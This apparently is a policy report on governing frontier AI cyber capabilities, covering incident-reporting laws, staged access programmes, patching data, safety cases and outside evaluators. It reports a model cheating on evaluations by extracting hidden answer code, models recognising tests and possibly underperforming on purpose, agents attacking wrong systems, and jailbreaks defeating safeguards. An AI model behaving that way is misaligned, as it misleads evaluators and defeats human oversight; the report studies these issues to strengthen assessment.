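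The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model also does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

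The wording on human oversight leaves a large gap for cyber misuse. Suppose a criminal closely directs a jailbroken model in a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage but injures nobody. On a plain reading, this is probably not a critical safety incident, because a human supervised the attack. The developer would have to report the same attack if the model had carried it out by itself.

New York's final law uses definitions close to California's but sets a much stricter deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's definition of an incident ends with the same requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

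The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code, as published in July 2025, also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights.

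| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual deadline** | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
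| **Who receives the usual report** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Follow-up** | The developer may amend its report | The developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

In both states, the 24-hour warning goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The EU periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also covers cases where the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm, so a developer that waits for proof could miss the deadline.

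A developer also gains little by delaying a decision under New York's wording. According to the New York State Senate, the 72 hours can start with facts that support a reasonable belief, even if nobody at the company has formally declared an incident. The log should therefore record when staff learned each important fact and when they reached a conclusion.

The first report can be short. California asks for the date of the event, why it qualifies for reporting, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center has an online portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. Developers can amend their reports, so they have no good reason to wait for a complete investigation before filing.

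The public will learn less from these incident reports than regulators do, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's emergency office must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports begin a year later.

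The commitment Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back covers any malicious activity, whether or not it causes a catastrophe, so in that respect it is broader than these laws. A developer's notification list should include such agreements as well as legal deadlines. An assessor could test the list by giving the staff on duty a realistic incident at 5 p.m. on a Friday and asking whom they must tell and by when. If the facts already support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, New York's deadline would be 5 p.m. on Monday, and a team that waits for its lawyers to return after the weekend would have only a few hours left.

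## Releasing in stages and restricting access by user

The damage from a failed safeguard depends partly on how many people can use the model at the time. Staged access keeps that number small at first. The developer can adjust who uses the model, which capabilities they get, and how much they can use them.

Anthropic adjusted the first two separately in June 2026. It expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026), giving more people the same model. Soon afterwards it released Fable 5 to everyone but blocked most offensive cyber work.

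Usage limits get less attention, although they slow attacks that need many attempts. If a stolen account allows 50 requests a day, an attack that needs 1,000 requests takes 20 days, which gives the developer time to notice. On Anthropic's Max plan, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models, but they can buy more usage, so this limit does little for safety.

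### Why a developer must be able to tighten access again

The damage from a mistake before the developer reverses it is roughly

users × harm per user per day × (days to notice + days to reverse)

A developer that widens access from 200 organisations to 2,000 can keep the possible damage the same by cutting the total time it takes to notice and reverse a mistake from 20 days to 2. A developer that can do this quickly can therefore widen access sooner, while one that can't reverse a step has to get every step right the first time. Even a fast reversal only prevents further harm, because attackers keep any exploits they have already written.

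On September 1, OpenAI began requiring individual members of its cyber programme to use hardware-backed passkeys, which are much harder to steal than passwords. Members without one return to the standard level of access but can still use ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This is a good design because the developer can remove the risky capability without cutting off ordinary work. A developer has to build such controls in advance. Anthropic had no way to restrict its models by nationality in June, so it had to switch them off for everyone.

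### Anthropic's verification tiers

Project Glasswing began in April with companies and organisations that build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, and would soon be available in partners' security products.

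On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered one level of access to less capable models. Anthropic now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
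| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic reviews every new application for this tier together with the US government.

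Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and attest that they use certain security controls. For Defense Access, these include multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. An attestation is only the organisation's own statement, so an assessor should ask how often Anthropic checks it. Software can enforce some of the rules. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

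No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. Anthropic also requires data retention by default, and people review its automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support this review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with a retention exemption. Holding back access where monitoring doesn't work is sensible, but the exemption leaves a gap that an assessor should examine.

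Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients, who may receive finished work but cannot prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.

### OpenAI's and Google's schemes

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for defensive work, open to individuals and organisations, and a Red tier for advanced security testing, open only to organisations. What each tier unlocks depends on the model, according to OpenAI:

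| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue members therefore get less from the newest models than from older ones. This lets OpenAI stage each model's release separately, so approval for one model doesn't automatically loosen the safeguards on the next.

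Individuals applying for OpenAI's Daybreak access go through an ID check and the kind of identity screening that banks use. Organisations describe their security work and may have to provide further proof. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects, and users may also have to switch it on for a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from approved network addresses, and customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's access rules don't include the total number of members. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

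When Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners in July, it published neither selection criteria nor a date for general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. In September, Google launched the Fairwind Program with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) named governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms as the first groups to get access.

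Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may use the cyber models for authorized attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis. They may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use the models, and can't share or resell access. This tracking is useful, but an assessor would also want to know what Google itself can see of partners' use.

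Google used the programme again for its next large models. It released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted defenders, without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Later in October, it also released Gemini 4 Carbon first to vetted defenders (Kovacs, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, 2026).

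### Whether a head start leads to fixes

The main argument for staged release is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The public got Fable 5 only 63 days after Glasswing began, less than the 90 days that software companies usually get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But Fable 5's safeguards held back its most dangerous cyber abilities, so defenders keep their head start until attackers defeat the safeguards, steal access or get a comparable model elsewhere.

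This head start could end if even one other developer releases a comparable model without good safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected similar models to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. OpenAI and Google are prolonging the head start by restricting their strongest cyber models too.

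Mozilla provides the best evidence that early access leads to fixes. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla's developers used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number they had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. By the time of that update, Glasswing partners together had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, but that is a count of discoveries, not repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own software.

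The record for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is easier to examine. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find there, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
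| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled, with more than six new reports for every new patch. The backlog may overstate the danger, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check and could include false alarms. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many have.

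*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The ledger keeps many details sealed until a disclosure deadline passes, so it probably lags behind the dashboard's total of 629. But the difference also means outsiders can't yet verify most of the fixes.

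Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck seems to have misread about 1,650 of them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. An earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives better evidence that others found some flaws first, because it identified 18 that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same findings those ratings. Counts based on Claude's ratings therefore probably exaggerate how many serious flaws the programme has found.

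Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities whose discovery VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic. We can't tell from the number alone whether the programme found little of use to attackers, or whether it worked and defenders fixed the flaws in time.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic reported in its own May update that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Yet customers had used Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. How quickly flaws get fixed seems to depend at least as much on who maintains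 the code as on how powerful the model is. A developer should therefore give early access first to organisations that can repair their own software, and fund maintainers before sending them thousands of reports.

AI can also produce patches that look complete but aren't. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities, using the reduced safeguards that each company gives verified defenders. Both models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a count of patches can overstate how many flaws were fully repaired.

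### Defenders who are left out

Giving access to the most important organisations first tends to favour large ones. A small hospital may have no security team, and a small testing firm may struggle to meet the requirements for managed devices and background checks. If the head start ends before these smaller organisations get access, they face better-equipped attackers with no time to prepare.

Small defenders without direct access to the model still get some benefits. When a Glasswing partner fixes a browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. Small defenders can also hire an approved firm to use the model for them, and any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, with publicly available models. But updates to common software don't fix a hospital's own programs or its badly configured network. Of these schemes, the Defense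 Access tier serves small defenders best, because individuals can apply and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

### What early users can and can't reveal

Another reason to release in stages is that early users expose problems while the group is still small. During Glasswing, for example, maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports, and Anthropic later set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

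However, a release to vetted defenders is a poor test of the safeguards meant for the general public. Defenders often use the model with some of those safeguards lifted and have little reason to attack the rest. A small group can also miss rare problems. If none of 200 organisations misuses a model, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 in 10,000 similar organisations. With 650 organisations, that upper limit falls to about 0.5%. Misuse may also be more common among later users, since developers usually admit the most trustworthy applicants first.

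### How well vetting limits the harm

Staging should also limit how much harm anyone can do while evidence comes in. One weakness is account theft. If 200 organisations each filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have access. If each account independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of theft in a year, the chance that thieves would get at least one is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99%

Hardware keys that cut the chance per account to 1 in 100,000 would reduce this to about 5%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why strong login rules matter even for a small programme. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant authentication for the higher tiers and will require it for Defense Access from December 15.

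Secure logins don't stop a dishonest employee, or an honest one who lets an agent attack the wrong system. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, rightly argues that being admitted by a vendor doesn't make a company ready to use the model. The developer's checks should continue after admission. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An assessor could choose ten recent sessions and ask for the approvals, which would be much better evidence than a general promise in an application.

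### Conditions for the next stage

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* made general release depend on "highly robust safeguards" that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Within days, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were strong enough and released Fable 5. The safeguards may well have been nearly finished when Anthropic wrote the first announcement. But without a published target, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met the required standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

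An assessor should demand written conditions before the current stage begins, with numbers that the developer can't adjust after seeing the results. They might look like this:

| Condition for widening | Evidence | Reason to tighten or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards resist skilled attackers | Outside testers find no severe jailbreak of the final version in an agreed number of hours | Someone finds a severe jailbreak that the developer can't quickly block |
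| Accounts are hard to steal | Staged thefts from a sample of members fail | A thief gets access to exploit development |
| Monitoring catches approved users who misuse access | Reviewers find staged misuse within an agreed time | Flags arrive faster than reviewers can examine them |
| Defenders have used the head start | Early users have installed fixes for an agreed share of serious flaws | Reports overwhelm the people who have to write patches |

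Each stage should also have a review date. Narrow access disadvantages the defenders it excludes, so a restriction meant for two months shouldn't continue for a year just because nobody reconsidered it.

The developer should rehearse restricting access before it widens it. It could create a test organisation with Red Team Access, reduce it to Defense Access, and time how long the change takes in every app, API and cloud platform. The test should include agents already running and connections already open. Anthropic says Mythos access through cloud partners starts about five business days after approval. That delay is acceptable for granting access but would be far too slow for removing it in an emergency. The rehearsal should also cover narrower restrictions, such as blocking one capability for one tier, so that switching the model off for everyone isn't the only option.

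### Models with published weights

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep a copy, run it without the developer's classifiers or logs, and train away its refusals. The developer can remove the files from its own website, but it can't recall the copies, close the accounts of people who use them or limit their usage.

Published weights do have advantages for defenders. A small firm can use them without anyone's approval and keep its code on its own computers. Flynn warns that smaller open-weight models might struggle with complex repairs and require teams to build their own tools, though Google has a commercial interest in that comparison.

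A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can still stage the release by offering the model as an online service first, where the developer can observe misuse and withdraw access. But good results from that service depend partly on safeguards that won't protect downloaded copies, so before publication an assessor should test what the model can do after a skilled person has removed its refusals and trained it further for attacks.

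## Who checks the assessment and how it becomes a release decision

An assessment gives a developer capability scores, refusal rates, red-team reports and timings from a few drills. To turn these results into a release decision, developers usually place the model in a risk tier, apply the safeguards that tier requires, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Placing the model in a tier

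The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds in February 2026. The table gives three of them, along with OpenAI's two levels as its April 2025 policy defined them:

| Developer | Level | What a model at that level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of unknown flaws |
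| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Cyber 1 | Take over a company-sized network that follows best practice, without human help |
| OpenAI | High | Remove the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |

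Meta's level is the easiest to test. A tester can build a fully patched network with multi-factor authentication and see whether the model takes it over, although the Forum notes that companies don't agree on what counts as best practice. Applying Google's level requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do, so two careful people could easily reach different answers about the same model.

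The Forum also found that the thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally leave out well-resourced groups such as state hackers, who could do the most harm. This is a serious gap for a model like Mythos 5, which builds a browser exploit in 88% of attempts and so saves time for experts too.

A developer can exceed what a tier requires, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safeguards after placing Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber tiers. A top tier doesn't rule out a release. Campus Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, yet OpenAI released a public version. In practice, a tier sets the minimum safeguards, and the release depends on whether the developer thinks its safeguards are strong enough.

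### The argument that the remaining risk is acceptable

A good policy has a rule that sets the safeguards for each tier and that outsiders can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes such rules as pairs of thresholds. One is a level of danger, measured for example by how often the model builds a working exploit with its safeguards off. The other is a level of protection, measured for example by how long skilled testers take to find a severe jailbreak. If the model reaches the danger threshold, its safeguards must reach the protection threshold, and if they can't, the developer pauses.

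For example, a developer might require any model that succeeds in more than half of the Firefox attempts to withstand 100 hours of expert attack on its final safeguards. Mythos 5 would have triggered that rule. Anthropic counted thousands of hours of red-teaming before it launched Fable 5, but not all of that work targeted the final safeguards, so whether Fable 5 passed might have depended on the word "final" in the rule.

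Engineers call the written argument a safety case. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on one of these claims:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- **Control:** safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the capability.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Anthropic can no longer make the inability argument for its strongest models on cyber tasks, so the case for Fable rests mainly on control. The alignment argument matters when an agent attacks the wrong system without anyone misusing the model, as happened in the July incidents.

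A safety case also needs a stated limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model contributes to a cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage. Suppose too that 100 capable groups try to misuse the model each year, that each has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards unnoticed, and that a group that gets through has a 1% chance of causing such an attack. The chance of at least one such attack is

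1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.01)^100 ≈ 2%

This is 20 times the limit. To meet it, the developer would have to cut each group's chance of getting through from 2% to 0.1%. The formula also assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently. If someone published a universal jailbreak, all 100 groups might get through, and the chance would rise to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

These numbers are invented, and some would be very hard to estimate. Writing them down is still useful because a critic can then dispute a particular number instead of the word "acceptable". Few developers come close to doing this. Stelling and colleagues scored every company they examined below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

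### Whether any result would stop a release

That study, from SaferAI, scored twelve developers' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that adopted all the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

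The governance findings matter most for a release decision. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and no other company scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

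The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which applies the standards of much older industries to a young one. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by Campos, who is also an author of this study. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, so a careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a vague policy. The study also predates the releases of 2026. But companies don't need new science to write down who can veto a release, so the industry's youth is a poor excuse for leaving that out.

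Developers' actions in 2026 are better evidence than what they wrote. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, which shows that a capability result can stop a general release. The evidence that a safeguard result can do the same is weaker. AISI's progress toward a universal jailbreak didn't stop the release of Fable 5. Releasing it may have been the right choice, but no published rule stated how much progress would have been enough to prevent the release.

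Before testing starts, an assessor should ask the developer who will decide whether to release the model, who, if anyone, can overrule a decision to release it, and which test results would delay the release. It would also help to ask which past release the developer delayed because of a test, and what the test found.

### What is required and what is voluntary

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access first to vetted users. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

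California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use of their models as well as public releases. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to violate.

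The US executive order of June 2, 2026 sets up a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. Developers whose models cross a classified threshold are asked to give the government early access, but this is voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the first release to "trusted partners". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes it as 30 days before general release. The difference matters for staged access because officials see the model before any outside defender does under the first reading, while vetted defenders could already be using it under the second.

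In August, the White House finalised the details of the hacking tests. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the government invites companies to take part and can't compel them. When Rozen (2026) reported the news in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, the White House official had not yet explained which metrics the government would use or how it would report results.

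Companies made further promises in a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before they have common standards to audit against.

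| | Refusals | Logging | Incident response | Staged access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** | An example of a safeguard | No fixed period for keeping users' prompts | Reports with deadlines | An example of a safeguard |
| **California's act** | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | Reports with deadlines | Whatever the framework promises |
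| **June executive order** | Not the subject of its benchmark | No public requirement | A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Early access for the government and trusted partners |
| **August hacking tests** | Not measured, as far as is public | Not measured, as far as is public | Not measured, as far as is public | Timing of tests only |
| **September accord** | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards |

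None of these sets a minimum refusal rate, a maximum rate of over-refusal or a retention period for prompts. Incident reporting is the only item with firm deadlines. The US tests measure what a model can do, and a model that scores very high on them could still be reasonable to release behind good safeguards. A developer could also satisfy every row of the table with safeguards that a skilled attacker defeats in an afternoon.

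### Comparing the outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are only as useful as what the developer lets them see and what they can publish without its permission.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which seems to have since been renamed, tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public learned its verdict from Anthropic. As part of its closer work with the government, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the agencies' research. It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak so that officials can test them. These commitments are good, especially the last one, but they are voluntary.

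The June order divided testing among several national security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), instead of giving the centre the leading role, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. This would take longer, but it would allow a second opinion without publishing a benchmark that attackers could exploit.

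AISI publishes much more. The British government set it up in 2023, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied in about two years. But developers choose whether to submit their models, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on them.

That dependence became a problem in September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until US authorities had tested them. All three came out on September 22. A senior US official described this as standing policy for American companies' new frontier models, but neither company had responded to Kelly's request for confirmation. It was the second time in a month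 that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the exclusion wasn't permanent, but an evaluator that sees a model only after launch can't inform the decision to launch it.

After its agents attacked real people and organisations in July, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume. The pause was sensible, but it meant that AISI wasn't running its riskiest cyber tests when those September models came out. A developer that relies on one outside evaluator should plan for that evaluator being unavailable.

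Private evaluators often get better access on stricter terms. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Even with this access, METR didn't get a clear answer about the model's ability, because its estimate depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

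*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's assessment of a report from August. The reviewers had seen only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact anything they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but a right of veto weakens even favourable reviews, because readers may never learn of reviews that a company blocks.

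Both companies have since offered better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October, gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports themselves. OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What limits publication |
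|---|---|---|
| US centre | Models and safeguards that companies share voluntarily | Government decides what to release; Anthropic announced the Fable 5 verdict |
| AISI | Models that companies submit, sometimes before release | Publishes its own reports |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, "railfree" version and raw reasoning | OpenAI's approval |
| METR on the August risk report | The internal report only | Anthropic's veto, which it didn't use |
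| METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee can see | Narrow redactions |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI, from November | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and delays on request |

The embedded evaluators have the best combination of access and independence so far. Their main weakness is that they can report a bad result but can't stop the release. The company can also withdraw their access, which could make them reluctant to publish harsh findings. An assessor should ask whether an evaluator's contract protects it from losing access after a critical report.

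### Models that recognise tests

Even a fully independent evaluator can be misled if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. On December 2, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, said that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

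In the worst case, a model would misbehave only when it didn't suspect a test. If testers run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour, they would normally conclude that the true rate is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those trials, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Real use might include far more runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

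The danger also differs between kinds of results. If Mythos 5 builds a working exploit, the exploit works whether or not the model suspects a test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might underperform on purpose. Most cyber classifiers assess the conversation independently of the model, so its suspicion shouldn't improve their recall. Probes are a possible exception, since they read the model's internal activity, which might look different in a test. Refusal rates and tests of agent behavior are most at risk because they depend on what the model chooses to do. The control argument for Fable is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than any alignment argument.

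There is already evidence that a model's results can change when it recognises a test. OpenAI acknowledged that awareness of being tested had influenced some behavioural evaluations of current models. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness affected a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because a reader can't correct a score for a bias of unknown size and direction.

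The most encouraging reply comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

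This is good evidence that recognition doesn't always make models look safer. It is less reassuring about test scores in general, because a score that is too low is also inaccurate. The comparison also can't include undetected misbehaviour in real use, and it doesn't measure how models respond to deliberate misuse.

Another reply is to make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers found that models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often in simulated deployments as in production, unlike in traditional tests. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rates better than one baseline in 8 of 11 cases and better than another in all 4. These samples are small, and rare attacks may never appear in simulated ordinary use, but a developer can check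 the predictions after release, which few other pre-release tests allow.

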